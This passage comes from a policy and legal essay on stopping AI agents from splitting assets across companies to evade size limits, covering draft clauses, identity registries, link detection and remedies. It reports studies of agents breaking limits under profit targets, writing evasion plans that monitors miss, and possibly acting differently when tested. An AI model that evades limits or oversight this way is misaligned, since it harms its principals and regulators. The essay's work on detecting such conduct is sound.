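These clauses all depend on purpose and are written on the assumption that some person or company has one. If the warehouse agent opens nine more companies without being asked, its principal has no purpose of evading the limit. Tying each of the agent's actions to a human, as Arbel and colleagues propose, would identify the principal but not the principal's purpose.

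Cases of this kind may be common. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models in simulated business roles, including managing an investment portfolio under a position limit. When the user asked them to break the limit, all eight stayed within it every time they acted. When they had only a return target, two models broke the limit in 92 and 94 percent of the cases in which they acted, and two others in more than 30 percent. These models exceeded the limit openly, so the test doesn't show that they would have split. But it suggests that an agent may be most likely to evade a limit when there is no improper order for an investigator to find.

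One solution is to treat the agent's purpose as the principal's, much as the casino rule treats an employee's knowledge as the casino's. "Purpose" would mean only that the limit explains what the agent did. Sometimes the agent's own records will show this. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, tested fraud monitoring on simulated payment sessions, some of which contained written reasoning that included a plan for evasion. Their company's detector flagged 72 percent of the 29 sessions with such reasoning. A widely used security scanner flagged none, because it is designed to detect attempts to override a model's rules.

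If an agent writes down no plan, an investigator could test the FTC's question with an experiment. The investigator restores the agent's files as they were before it opened the nine companies, then runs it many times, half with the $10 million limit in its briefing and half without. If the agent opens extra companies in 80 of 100 runs with the limit and in 5 of 100 without it, the limit is very probably the reason. If it opens them in 80 runs either way, it probably had another reason, such as protecting the other warehouses from a lawsuit over a fire at one of them. The test needs the same version of the model, which the vendor may have retired. An agent might also behave differently if it recognised that it was being tested.

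Even a convincing experiment would not show whether the principal was guilty. A principal who never knew of the companies did not choose to evade anything, and it would be harsh to convict them because of what their software was responding to.

### Four ways to draft the rule

A ban could apply only if the regulator proved that a person divided the holdings to stay under the limit. This draft would catch few innocent people, but it would miss agents that split holdings without being asked and many principals who gave vague instructions. The warehouse owner who wrote "keep growing, and keep every company compliant" might well win. A principal would also be better off knowing less about what the agent was doing.

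Holding principals liable when they "knew or should have known" removes the incentive to avoid finding out what their agents are doing. The regulator would have to prove that a reasonable principal would have noticed the splitting. Nine registration fees and nine tax returns should be enough, but an agent that paid the fees itself and kept the paperwork in its own files could leave little to notice. Officials who already know the outcome may also overestimate how obvious it was, which would disadvantage small owners without technical staff. The standard would probably become stricter as research accumulates. After results like those of Ling and colleagues, a principal who gives an agent nothing but a profit target can hardly claim that a breach was unforeseeable. Checking the agent once at launch may not be enough, because some models Ling and colleagues tested complied at first but began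 breaking rules as performance targets rose.

The ban could ignore purpose altogether, as the rule for adding up a day's cash deposits does. The regulator would have to prove common control, then add the holdings together and apply the limit to the total. This would cover an agent that splits without being asked, and also the owner who separated the warehouses only to contain lawsuits. It is right to include that owner, because one agent still directs $90 million. But the people under investigation would often hold the evidence the regulator needed to prove common control.

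A presumption of common control would shift part of that burden to the owner. Once the regulator proved certain facts, such as shared ownership, the owner would have to prove that the companies were separate. The Digital Markets Act works in a similar way once a company passes its thresholds. In November 2025, Apple told the Commission that its advertising and maps services had passed them, but argued in the same filing that neither was an important gateway between businesses and users. The Council of the European Union notes that the Commission then had 45 working days to assess whether Apple's claims were sufficiently substantiated. Apple can afford to argue such a case, but an honest small owner might lose one because its vendor deletes logs after 30 days.

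| Draft | Who has to prove what | Splitting it would miss | Who it could wrongly catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of purpose | The regulator proves that a person meant to evade the limit | Unasked splitting and vague instructions | Few people |
| "Knew or should have known" | The regulator proves that a reasonable principal would have noticed | Splitting that the agent hid well | Small owners judged with hindsight |
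| Aggregation whatever the purpose | The regulator proves common control | Groups whose links it can't prove | Companies it wrongly links |
| Rebuttable presumption | The regulator proves specific links, then the owner proves separateness | Groups that avoid those links | Separate companies with poor records |

The choice between the last two depends on the unclear cases, because whoever has the burden of proof loses those. Suppose a regulator investigates 1,000 pairs of companies and the evidence is unclear for 400 of them, 120 of which are under common control. If the regulator has the burden, it fails to combine those 120 pairs. If the owners have it, the regulator wrongly combines the other 280 pairs, which are independent companies.

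A presumption therefore makes sense only after the regulator has proved facts that make common control likely. If wrongly combining a pair is three times as bad as missing one, those facts should make common control at least 75 percent likely. In the earlier calculation, a match on a rare model with no other link made it only 47 percent likely, even though just 1 business in 10,000 used that model. If a shared owner has already raised the chance to 1 in 100, and both companies also use a model that only 1 in 500 comparable businesses use, the chance rises to 82 percent. The 1 in 100 starting figure is a guess, but the calculation shows why the regulator should have to prove two different kinds of link.

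Automated monitoring is too inaccurate to replace those links. Srivastava and Paul's detector flagged 53 percent of sessions with structured payments and 6.5 percent of innocent ones. If a monitor for splitting were equally accurate, and 100 of 10,000 companies were splitting, it would flag 53 of them along with about 644 innocent companies. A flag could justify a request for records but not a presumption.

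### A model clause

The rules on cash deposits separate the requirement to add deposits together from the offence of splitting them, and a ban on splitting AI agents can do the same. The clause below adds holdings together whatever the purpose, applies a presumption once the regulator has proved two kinds of link, and reserves blame for people who meant to evade the limit.

> 1. The size limit applies to the combined holdings of all companies under common control, regardless of why the holdings were divided.
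> 2. Companies are under common control if one person or AI agent can direct their business decisions, change the instructions of the agents that run them or move their assets, or if the companies act together in using their assets. Supplying a model is not in itself control.
> 3. The regulator must presume common control if it proves that
>    (a) one person owns at least 10 percent of each company, or one company or its agent set up or manages the other; and
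>    (b) their agents use the same uncommon model or substantially the same instructions, or the companies have repeatedly transferred assets to each other without fair payment.
> 4. Companies are exempt from paragraph 1, even if they have a common owner, if they prove that throughout the period in question
>    (a) no person or agent directed both companies' decisions or wrote both sets of instructions;
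>    (b) neither company's agents could read the other's memory or plans; and
>    (c) the companies dealt with each other at fair prices.
> 5. No person may divide holdings, or instruct or knowingly allow an agent to divide them, for the purpose of staying under the limit while keeping common control. The regulator must prove this purpose, but need not prove that the person knew the division was unlawful.

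The owner with 30 percent of each warehouse company falls under paragraph 2 because one agent directs all ten companies, so the regulator needs neither the presumption nor proof of purpose. The ten memberless companies are also under common control because one agent directs them all, and the controller can be an agent. The dentist who rents the same popular model has neither kind of link in paragraph 3, so the presumption doesn't apply.

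If an agent splits holdings without being asked, paragraph 1 still combines them, but the principal has not broken paragraph 5. The principal does break it if they discover the nine companies and keep them to stay under the limit. American prosecutors can't rely on the presumption in a criminal case under paragraph 5, because they must prove every element of the crime.

The exemption leaves some risk, because someone who owns two companies outright could replace both managers at any time. Under paragraph 4, that power doesn't count as long as the owner doesn't use it to direct both companies. The futures rule makes a similar allowance for wholly owned companies. An owner who wants the exemption must keep dated instruction files and access logs from the first day, because a missing record counts against the companies.

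Paragraph 2 is harshest when agents belonging to many different owners begin to act together on their own. If a thousand agents began pooling their owners' money through a shared message board, the clause would combine the holdings of a thousand people who had never met. The clause should therefore define "act together" to require a lasting arrangement over the use of assets, and it should give owners a chance to disconnect their agents before the limit applies to their combined holdings.

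## Registering copies and finding hidden links

A regulator can combine the holdings of two companies only after it has established that they are linked. It can require owners to declare every agent and copy in advance, or it can look for signs that supposedly separate agents are under common control. A result from computer science explains why declaration requires an authority that can tell one person from another.

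### Why identities need an authority

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur proved that a computer on a network can't know whether two identities belong to different parties, unless a trusted authority vouches for them or some very unrealistic conditions hold. The computer sees only messages, and an identity can be just a cryptographic key. Anyone can generate as many keys as they like.

Without an authority, the computer can test the strangers itself or let identities it has already accepted vouch for them. These methods fail in four ways.

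1. The computer could give each stranger a puzzle that keeps an ordinary machine busy for a full minute. Someone with a hundred times the computing power can solve 100 puzzles in that minute and present 100 identities.
2. If the computer tests strangers at different times, even an ordinary machine can pass under one name, then under the next, without limit.
3. If a newcomer needs five accepted identities to vouch for it, an attacker who gets five accepted can vouch for any number of fakes.
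4. Honest members can be fooled too if they run their tests at different times. With 1,000 honest members and five vouchers needed, one ordinary machine can show a different identity to each group of five and get 200 accepted.

The methods would work only if everyone had nearly the same computing power, all members tested all identities at the same moment, and the number of vouchers required exceeded the number of dishonest participants. Douceur calls these conditions "neither justifiable as assumptions nor practically realizable" in a large system. The first condition is the most obviously false for a size limit, because an owner with $90 million can afford far more computing than a bakery. Allowances under a computing test would therefore be roughly proportional to wealth.

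An authority solves the problem only if it can ensure that each person gets one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for this. In practice, someone has to check people manually or in person, which is slow and expensive. The authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

Douceur also warns about relying on an authority that never agreed to verify identities. Some early systems identified computers by their network addresses, and so depended on the organizations that allocate them. An unrelated proposal to add a privacy feature to those addresses would have undermined the systems. A registry that identified owners by their telephone numbers would likewise depend on how carefully telephone companies sell SIM cards.

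### The owners behind 1.5 million agents

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, had a rule of one agent per human. Researchers who opened several accounts there found the rule trivial to get around, according to The Decoder. At the end of January, the security company Wiz discovered that anyone could access the site's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Anyone could use a simple loop to register agents as fast as they liked, and the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was AI software or a person with a script.

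Few owners had close to the average number of agents. eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* reports that Gal Nagli, a security researcher, said a single agent had registered 500,000 of the accounts for him. Fortune (2026) later put the figure at 1 million. If all of those accounts were among the 1.5 million, the other owners had an average of about 60 agents each using the lower figure, or 30 using the higher one.

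The number of owners is also uncertain. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) classified 18,651 accounts on the social network X that owned Moltbook agents. Of these, 30.9 percent had no followers, which suggests that someone created them just for Moltbook. Another 6.7 percent had names in a format typical of automated sign-ups, five letters followed by eight digits. Some of these accounts surely belonged to real newcomers, but the number of separate people could be well below 17,000.

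A Moltbook account gave its holder only the right to post and vote. If each registry entry came with a $10 million allowance, people would try much harder to get extra entries.

### Registries that add up copies

Blycha and colleagues propose a registry as part of their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). Each agent's entry names, or at least leads to, a legal person who answers for the agent. An agent needs permission to copy itself, and the software that supervises it allows a copy only if the copy gets its own entry, as a child of its maker's entry. The copy's powers can't exceed its maker's. Because copying happens too quickly for anyone to approve each case, the responsible person decides in advance how many copies the agent may make, whether those copies may make more, and which models and machines they may run on.

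An agent and its copies form what Blycha and colleagues call a collection. AULA can set a ceiling for each copy and another for the whole collection, and a size limit needs the second. In the design Baxi proposes in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026), each agent registers a hash of its weights (a short code computed from the file) and gets a budget based on its results in reliability tests. Baxi proves that agents that pass work among themselves can't reach a higher budget level than their weakest member. But the design doesn't limit their combined budget, so if the weakest member's level allows $10 million, ten copies at that level can handle $100 million between them. Baxi leaves the hostile use of sub-agents as an open problem.

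Blycha and colleagues designed AULA mainly to settle who is responsible for what an agent does, so it would need two changes before it could enforce a size limit. First, the law would have to set the limit, whereas under AULA the responsible person sets most of the ceilings. Second, AULA would have to account for owners who use several companies, since a company can be the responsible legal person. Otherwise, the warehouse owner could register one agent under each of ten companies and have ten separate collections, each with $9 million and within its ceiling.

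*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, suggests giving each human at most one root credential, a master digital identity from which all of that person's other credentials derive. Every agent would carry a visible link to its human principal. Reid and colleagues were concerned with agents that build a false reputation by praising themselves under other names. With these links, a reputation system could disregard ten endorsements that all lead back to one person. A regulator could use the same links to add up a person's holdings, so the ten warehouse collections would share one $10 million allowance.

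### One spending request

Suppose the warehouse owner has complied with the limit. The owner's agent and four copies of it run several companies, which together hold $8.5 million. One copy, which may spend up to $3 million per purchase, submits a request to borrow $2 million and buy a building in Ohio. A registry that combined the two designs could handle the request as follows.

1. The copy sends the bank a loan application with its credential. The bank's software checks the digital signature and confirms that the credential is still valid. If the copy had no entry in the registry, the bank would refuse at this point.
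2. The software follows the copy's entry to its maker's entry, and from there to the owner's root credential.
3. It compares the $2 million with the copy's own ceiling of $3 million, and the request passes.
4. The registry adds the $2 million to the $8.5 million that the owner's agents already hold. The total of $10.5 million is over the limit, so the purchase can't go ahead.
5. The request goes to the owner. Under AULA an agent can't approve a request from a copy it made, so the original agent has no way to wave it through. The owner can't raise a legal limit either, but can sell another building first or look for one that costs $1.5 million or less.
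6. The registry records the request and the result.

The fourth step must handle simultaneous requests. If two copies each ask for $1 million at once, and the registry checks each request separately against the existing total of $8.5 million, both pass even though together they raise the total to $10.5 million. The registry has to reserve the first $1 million before it answers the second request.

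The bank doesn't need to know what else the owner has. The registry could answer the bank with yes or no, and AULA's public record omits names and commercial terms. But somebody must be able to see the total, so a regulator would need more access than a bank. The regulator could also stop the whole group at once, because withdrawing the original agent's authority in AULA withdraws it from every copy beneath it.

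Parts of this already exist in payment networks. Reid and colleagues note that Mastercard's Agent Pay, which started in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and both banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. To help enforce a size limit, it would also have to identify the person behind the agent and everything else that person's agents own.

### What a registry would miss

One root credential per person doesn't stop an owner from using other people's, as ticket brokers have done with the accounts of friends and relatives. A registry can't distinguish a cousin who runs a warehouse company from one who only lends a name to it. But it can make splitting harder. A copy no longer brings its own allowance, so each extra $10 million again requires a human front, with the usual risk that the front will steal from the owner or testify against them.

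Some copies will run outside the registry. Blycha and colleagues concede that nothing in AULA prevents someone from copying a model with public weights onto their own hardware. They rely on banks, airlines and other businesses to turn away agents without an entry. This should work fairly well for mortgages and land, which an agent can get only through institutions that check the registry, but badly for anything sold by people who don't check it. It is also unclear who would register such agents. Reid and colleagues observe that a commercial platform can issue identities to its own agents but has no incentive to do so for agents it doesn't control.

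An owner may not need to hide any hardware, because keeping quiet about the agent is easier. The owner can sign every contract in person and tell the bank that a human runs the company, while the agent makes the decisions. Reid and colleagues say that disclosure is unenforceable even on ordinary websites, where an undeclared agent can use the pages meant for human customers. A duty to register would therefore need a penalty for false answers and inspectors to check some of them.

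Blycha and colleagues warn that an agent created before registration starts has no record of who made it, and that nobody can trace the copies it has already made. Lawmakers should probably open the registry well before the limit takes effect.

The last gap is technical. A registry of people can rely on each person having one body, but no comparable test exists for agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 standards and draft standards for the Ethereum blockchain, where many agents hold accounts. None of them guarantees that two agents with separate identities are really separate, and only 2 of the 13 that deal directly with AI are final. The paper lists model fingerprints, statements from the operator and deposits of money as possible foundations for a test. All three look weak for a size limit, because copies have the same fingerprint, the operator may be the one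 doing the splitting, and a rich owner can pay many deposits.

An identifier can be "unique" in two senses. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) requires that no two agents share an identifier, and keys that agents generate for themselves meet this requirement. A size limit requires that no actor have more than one identifier, which self-generated keys do not ensure.

Ramil and colleagues propose a framework that describes an agent by a hash of its weights, a record of its behaviour, its key and its link to a human owner. They acknowledge that the hash can't tell copies apart. The behaviour record shows whether an agent still acts as described. If a model should respond within 200 milliseconds and takes 220, somebody may have swapped it for another. This is useful to a customer, but it doesn't show how many agents one person has. Only the link to the owner helps with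 that, and it is only as reliable as the check on the owner.

### Signs of a hidden link

Investigators will have to look for groups that owners don't declare. The table lists the main kinds of evidence and why each might link unrelated parties.

| Evidence | What investigators could compare | Innocent reason for a match |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | The accounts that first put money into each company | One investor backs many independent businesses |
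| Payment for computing | The account that pays the model vendor or data centre | A reseller or bookkeeper pays for many clients |
| Keys | The cryptographic keys that sign for each agent | A contractor set up both systems, or a thief copied the key |
| Timing | The minutes in which each agent acts or falls silent | Office hours or the opening of a market |
| Behaviour | Wording, prices and the order of steps | The same popular model or template |
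| Model fingerprint | Weights, or typical patterns in the output | Everyone who rents that model matches |

Payments are probably the best place to start looking for hidden links. Someone has to pay for every copy's computing time and put money into each new company. Payment records are already kept for other reasons and are usually dated. Many different banks, vendors and data centres hold them, so a regulator would need legal power to collect them. Reid and colleagues say that nobody now sees the whole population of agents on the open internet, since no platform mediates between all of them.

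A shared key can be stronger evidence than a shared payment, because whoever holds the key can act as both agents. But keys can leak, as they did when the Moltbook database exposed the access keys of every agent on the site. Wiz found that anyone who had those keys could post as any agent, so during the leak, a message from an agent was poor evidence that its owner had sent it. An investigator should ask who else could have used a key before concluding that two agents belong together.

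Some registries use agents' endorsements of each other to look for links. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) describes one that compares the lists of agents that have endorsed any two members. It divides the number of endorsers the two share by the total number that have endorsed at least one of them, and links the two if the score reaches 0.8. For example, if each has nine endorsers and they share eight, there are ten endorsers in all and the score is exactly 0.8. The registry also attaches violations to the operator, so an operator can't shed a bad record by registering an agent again under a new name. Its designers set its thresholds while the system was small, and it is still unclear how well they would hold up against a determined attacker.

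Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, tried to detect linked agents in nine days of public data from Moltbook. They looked for identical posts, overlapping periods of activity, similar names and agents that replied to themselves. Of 27,269 agents, 3,734 (13.7 percent) showed at least one of these signs. Only 20 showed three or more. The largest operation posted the same cryptocurrency command 2,411 times under 136 names, which is hard to explain without a single operator.

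Weaker signs, such as being active at the same times, need more caution, because two agents in the same time zone will overlap a good deal even if they are unconnected. Zhang and colleagues found 160 pairs of agents that were active at largely the same times, including one pair with a 95.3 percent overlap. They also found that agents in general were busiest during North American and European office hours, because their owners were awake then.

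Names are even less reliable. *The Moltbook Illusion* grouped agents whose names were the same after removing numbers and common endings, and put 31 percent of 22,020 agents into groups of three or more. One group had 167 agents called "coalition_node", which looks like the work of one owner. Another had 125 agents called "Gpt", an obvious name that many people could have chosen independently.

### False links among 100,000 agents

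Even a very accurate test produces many false links when investigators apply it to every pair of agents. A group of *n* agents forms *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 100,000 agents form about 5 billion. If the test wrongly links one unrelated pair in a million, it produces about 5,000 false links.

Whether 5,000 false links is too many depends on how many real links there are. Suppose the population includes 500 hidden groups of ten agents. Each group contains 45 pairs, which makes 22,500 real links. If the test finds 80 percent of them, it reports 18,000 real links and 5,000 false ones, so about 22 percent of the reported links are wrong. At a false-link rate of one in 100,000, it reports 50,000 false links, and about 74 percent of the reported links are wrong.

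Chains of links make this worse. If A is linked to B and B to C, an investigator may put all three in one group even though nothing connects A to C directly. Each false link involves two agents, so 50,000 false links among 100,000 agents average one per agent. Above that average, a chain can keep growing until it includes much of the population, because each agent reached through a false link leads on average to more than one new agent. Below it, the chain soon dies out.

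The table shows roughly how large the biggest group of strangers would become from false links alone, if errors fell on pairs at random.

| False-link rate | False links | Average per agent | Biggest group of strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 500 | 0.01 | 3 agents |
| 1 in 1 million | 5,000 | 0.1 | 6 agents |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50,000 | 1 | around 2,000 agents |
| 1 in 50,000 | 100,000 | 2 | about 80,000 agents |

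Between the last two rows the error rate only doubles, but the biggest group grows about fortyfold. Applying a size limit to that group's combined holdings would be absurd, because most of its members would never have heard of one another.

In practice, the turning point would come at a lower error rate, because many owners will lawfully run several agents. Suppose each of 10,000 owners has ten agents, and the registry has correctly linked each owner's ten. One false link between two owners' agents then joins all twenty. An error rate of one in a million would produce 5,000 false links. Each link involves two owners, so that averages one per owner, and the turning point comes at an error rate ten times lower than before. If the same 100,000 agents were split among owners with 88 each, the Moltbook average, it would come at about one in 9 million.

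The number of false links also grows with the number of agents. A population of 1 million agents has about 500 billion pairs. Even if each owner had only one agent, a false-positive rate of one in a million would produce about 500,000 false links, again an average of one per agent. A test that works in a trial with a few thousand agents may therefore be useless for a whole country.

Investigators could reduce the number of false links by comparing fewer pairs. If they compared each agent only with 50 others that shared its funding source or computing account, there would be 2.5 million pairs instead of 5 billion. At a false-match rate of one in 100,000, they could expect 25 false links. The real figure would be higher, because businesses with the same lender are often in the same trade and so resemble each other, but it would still be manageable. However, investigators would miss any group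 that kept both its funding and its computing separate.

Requiring two signs also helps. If each sign wrongly matches one pair in 10,000, and the errors are independent, both will wrongly match one pair in 100 million, or 50 pairs in all. But signs often share a cause. Two customers of the same vendor may match in their model, wording and downtime simply because they share that vendor, so the three matches amount to one piece of evidence.

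A strict rule also misses obvious cases. Only 20 agents on Moltbook showed three or more signs, so a rule requiring three would have missed at least 116 of the 136 names that posted the same cryptocurrency command.

Investigators can also look at how densely a group is linked. When one agent runs ten warehouse companies, a good test should find links in most of the 45 pairs. Ten strangers joined in a chain by mistake may have only nine links among them. If the test wrongly links one in 100,000 pairs of strangers, the expected number of trios with all three pairs linked by mistake is about 0.17 among 100,000 agents, so there would probably be none. Requiring each new member to be linked to at least two existing members who are themselves linked would therefore prevent nearly all of the runaway chains in the table.

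That calculation assumes that errors occur at random, but some do not. If a bookkeeping firm pays the computing bills of 40 unrelated clients, a test based on payments links all 780 pairs, and the clients look as densely connected as a group that really is under common control. Investigators would have to identify such firms first and disregard links that run only through them.

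## Deciding a case from first finding to remedy

Links such as a shared bill or key only help an investigator choose which companies to examine. Someone then has to decide which of them are really one group and what to do about it. An invented case shows how these steps fit together.

The limit is $10 million in assets per agent, counted across everything under common control. Twelve warehouse companies hold $9 million each, and the same popular rented model runs all of them.

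- Companies 1 to 6 belong to one owner, Marsh.
- Companies 7 to 10 belong to two of Marsh's cousins and two former employees. Each company earns $450,000 a year and pays $360,000 of it to a consulting firm that Marsh owns.
- Companies 11 and 12 belong to a dairy cooperative and a retired couple, who have no dealings with Marsh or with each other.

A contractor called Ortiz writes the instructions for the agents in companies 1 to 10 and holds the login that can change them.

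### Which companies belong together

Marsh's six companies are the easy part of the case to decide because the share register shows a single owner. Their combined $54 million therefore counts against one limit and exceeds it by $44 million. Marsh could avoid this only by proving that the six run independently, which is hopeless while one person writes all their instructions.

An ownership test leaves out companies 7 to 10. Most of their profits reach Marsh, but that only gives Marsh a motive to control them. Ortiz's login is better evidence, but it isn't enough alone. Ortiz might also write instructions for thirty dentists, and those dentists would not belong to the group, because a contractor whom a client can overrule and dismiss has no real power over that client's business.

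The regulator therefore has to find out whose wishes Ortiz follows. Suppose the records show that Marsh emailed Ortiz in March to stop all buying in Ohio. Ortiz added that instruction to ten instruction files the same afternoon, and the four other owners found out weeks later. If the records show several episodes like this, the group consists of all ten companies and has $90 million.

| Basis for the finding | Companies | Combined assets | Main evidence |
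|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 1 to 6 | $54 million | Share register |
| Benefit and instructions | 1 to 10 | $90 million | Consulting fees, Marsh's emails, dated changes to the files |
| Shared weights | 1 to 12, plus every other customer of the model | At least $108 million | The vendor's billing records |

The finding of ten is the best supported. A finding of six would ignore good evidence of who makes the decisions. A finding of twelve would rest on a fact that is true of all the vendor's customers, so the same reasoning would include every one of them.

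### Evidence that would change the finding

If the owner of company 8 had twice made Ortiz remove an instruction that came from Marsh, and the consulting firm had done real work at a normal price, company 8 should no longer count as part of the group. The group's total would then fall to $81 million. If all four owners could show the same, only Marsh's six companies would remain in the group.

The regulator might also find two groups. Marsh might give the orders for companies 1 to 6, while Ortiz independently decides everything for companies 7 to 10. Marsh would then control $54 million and Ortiz $36 million. Both would be over the limit, but the regulator would have to pursue them separately.

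Company 11 would be counted as part of the group if the dairy cooperative's deposit on its building turned out to be Marsh's money and Ortiz's login opened its files. A link also came to light late in a German case. According to the Bundeskartellamt's *Clemens Tönnies fined for incomplete notification of a merger*, Germany's competition authority learned only during a merger review that the meat producer Clemens Tönnies had a link to a large group of sausage makers. The link was highly relevant to the review, and the authority prohibited the merger. It also fined Tönnies for omitting the link from the notification. A regulator of agents would need a similar penalty, because owners know about these links long before officials do.

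Even strong evidence of common management may not persuade a court. In *Sun Capital Partners III, LP v. New England Teamsters* (2019), the First Circuit considered two investment funds that owned a bankrupt brass manufacturer, which owed a pension fund $4.5 million. Under American law, businesses under common control share such debts, so that owners can't escape them by dividing their operations. Control required 80 percent ownership, and the funds held 30 and 70 percent.

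The same two men controlled both funds. Employees of their firm filled two of the manufacturer's three board seats, and the record showed no disagreement between the funds over how to run their joint holding company. A trial judge decided that the funds were in fact partners and together owned 100 percent of the manufacturer. The appeals court weighed eight factors and reversed. The funds had expressly denied any partnership, kept separate books, bank accounts and tax returns, and had mostly different investors. Of the 88 businesses in which they held interests, they shared only seven.

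Companies 7 to 10 would make many of the same arguments. Much of this evidence is paperwork, which an agent can easily produce for ten companies, so a rule against splitting should give it little weight and give more to the companies' history. The First Circuit observed that courts had often found hidden partnerships where people broke up an existing business, whereas these funds were investing in different businesses. If companies 7 to 10 bought their first buildings from Marsh just after the limit became law, they look like pieces of Marsh's business. The judges were also reluctant to impose the debt without a clearer sign that Congress wanted it, which is a good reason to spell out the test in the statute.

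### Reaching the rest of the group, or its owner

If the regulator fines company 3 $20 million, it can ordinarily collect only the $9 million that company 3 has. Under enterprise liability, the companies that make up one business are liable for each other's debts, so the regulator could collect the rest from the other nine. Veil piercing goes further, because a court disregards the company and makes the people behind it pay, which would put Marsh's house and savings at risk.

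The New York Court of Appeals explained the difference in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966). A cab had run down and severely injured John Walkovszky. It belonged to one of ten corporations, each with two cabs and apparently only the $10,000 of insurance per cab that the law required. Walkovszky alleged that the ten were really one business, with common financing, supplies, repairs, employees and garages. He sued all ten and William Carlton, who he said was a shareholder in each.

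The court rejected the claim against Carlton, as Walkovszky had written it, by five votes to two. If a corporation is a fragment of a larger business, the larger business has to pay. The shareholder has to pay only if the corporation is a dummy for someone who is really doing business personally, for example by moving personal money in and out of it at will. Walkovszky had described a divided business but had not given specific facts showing that Carlton did this.

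The judges had several reasons to hesitate before ruling against Carlton. The law allows people to incorporate precisely so that they can avoid personal liability. Thousands of New York drivers each owned a cab through a corporation with the minimum insurance, and the same ruling on these facts would have applied equally to them. The court thought that if the $10,000 minimum was too little to protect the public, the legislature should raise it.

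Judge Keating dissented and would have made Carlton pay. He argued that Carlton had deliberately kept the corporations short of capital and drained their income to avoid paying for accidents that were bound to happen. He relied on a U.S. Supreme Court decision that bars anyone from using a corporation to get around what lawmakers intended, "whether that was the aim or only the result of the arrangement". Those words would also cover an agent that split without being asked.

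Carlton's arrangement was small for the trade. In the New York Supreme Court's *Teller v. Clear Service Co* (1958), the owners had divided a fleet among 150 corporations, and the judge thought it clear that they had done so to limit what an accident victim could collect. The 1966 ruling did not end the case against Carlton. Walkovszky rewrote his complaint, and an appeals panel let it go forward in a later decision in *Walkovszky v. Carlton*. One judge dissented because he thought the complaint still failed to show that Carlton was doing business personally.

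Keating's argument is much stronger against Marsh than it was against Carlton, because Marsh's companies evade a size limit, while no law limited how many cabs Carlton could own. Lawmakers should still write enterprise liability into the statute instead of hoping that judges will supply it. Marsh's personal liability is a separate matter and should probably depend on proof that Marsh meant to evade the limit or treated the companies' money as personal funds.

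### Choosing a remedy

The regulator first has to stop the group from growing while the case continues. It should freeze new companies, purchases of buildings and unusual transfers, but let the ten existing companies go on paying wages and repairing roofs. A freeze on new copies of the agent would be clumsier, because an agent may start and delete dozens of instances a day just to answer tenants, and an existing instance could still take on an eleventh company.

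A fine has to reflect the size of the whole group. The $80 million above the limit earns $4 million a year at 5 percent, or $12 million over three years. If Marsh expects a one in four chance of being caught in that time, the fine must exceed $48 million to make splitting unprofitable on average. If Marsh could have earned 4 percent on bonds instead, splitting gained only $2.4 million, and a fine above $9.6 million would be enough. A fine of 10 percent of one company's assets would be $900,000, which Marsh could treat as a cost of doing business.

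Companies can sometimes escape a fine by reorganising. In 2014 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, fined 21 sausage manufacturers and 33 individuals about €338 million for running a cartel. Its *Sausage gap* (2017) reports that five of the companies then reorganised internally, which made their fines invalid under the law at the time. About €238 million, or 70 percent of the total, was lost. Germany changed the law in 2017 to make controlling parent companies responsible as well. In the authority's *Fines and liability amounts imposed for concluding agreements*, its president calls the new powers an effective tool against this kind of evasion, although he is judging his own agency's work.

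Shared liability would help in the same way, because Marsh could no longer avoid a fine by emptying the company that owed it. But Marsh could still move buildings out of all ten companies before the judgment, so shared liability works best with a freeze. It can also hurt outsiders. A bank that lent to company 8 after checking that company's accounts would then have a borrower that owed $48 million. Marsh and Ortiz would also still run whatever is left after the ten companies have paid.

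A forced sale does reduce the group's size. To get down to $10 million, the group would have to sell $80 million of warehouses. If selling quickly lowered prices by 15 percent, the sellers would lose $12 million. Buyers could also be hard to find, since another agent-run company that already holds $9 million has room for only $1 million more. The remedy would most likely fail because a friend of Marsh bought the warehouses and left Marsh's agent in charge.

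Real separation is usually the better remedy, because each company is already small enough to be lawful by itself. Marsh can keep one. Companies 7 to 10 already have other owners, and if those owners take charge in earnest and stop paying the consulting fees, nobody has to buy them. Only five companies, worth $45 million, need new owners. The order would need conditions such as these:

1. Each company has its own instruction writer, who takes no orders from Marsh or Ortiz.
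2. Each company has new passwords and its own storage. Its agent keeps the tenant records but loses the old group's plans and messages.
3. Marsh doesn't lend the buyers the purchase price or keep an option to buy the companies back.
4. For two years, the companies report every deal they make with one another.

The second condition matters because copies can coordinate without communicating directly, as Anthropic's sellers did when they matched prices through a public board. An agent that remembers which buildings its old partners wanted could keep avoiding those buildings. Even with new files, copies of one model might divide the market in a similar way, so the reports would have to continue long enough to show whether the companies ever compete.

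### If the group splits again

Marsh could comply with the order and register new companies a few days later. American trucking regulators have fought this problem for years. After a fatal bus crash in Sherman, Texas, in 2008, investigators found that the operator was a new version of a company that the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) had recently shut down. The FMCSA's *Amendment to Agency Rules of Practice* (2012) lets the agency shut down such "reincarnated" companies and merge their safety records with those of their predecessors. It also covers an owner who shifts customers, vehicles and drivers to an existing sister company.

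The rule applies only if the company meant to avoid regulation or a bad record. A safety group wanted the FMCSA to drop the intent requirement, and the trucking industry wanted intent to count for more than the other factors. The agency rejected both changes. It expected to shut down fewer than 50 companies a year.

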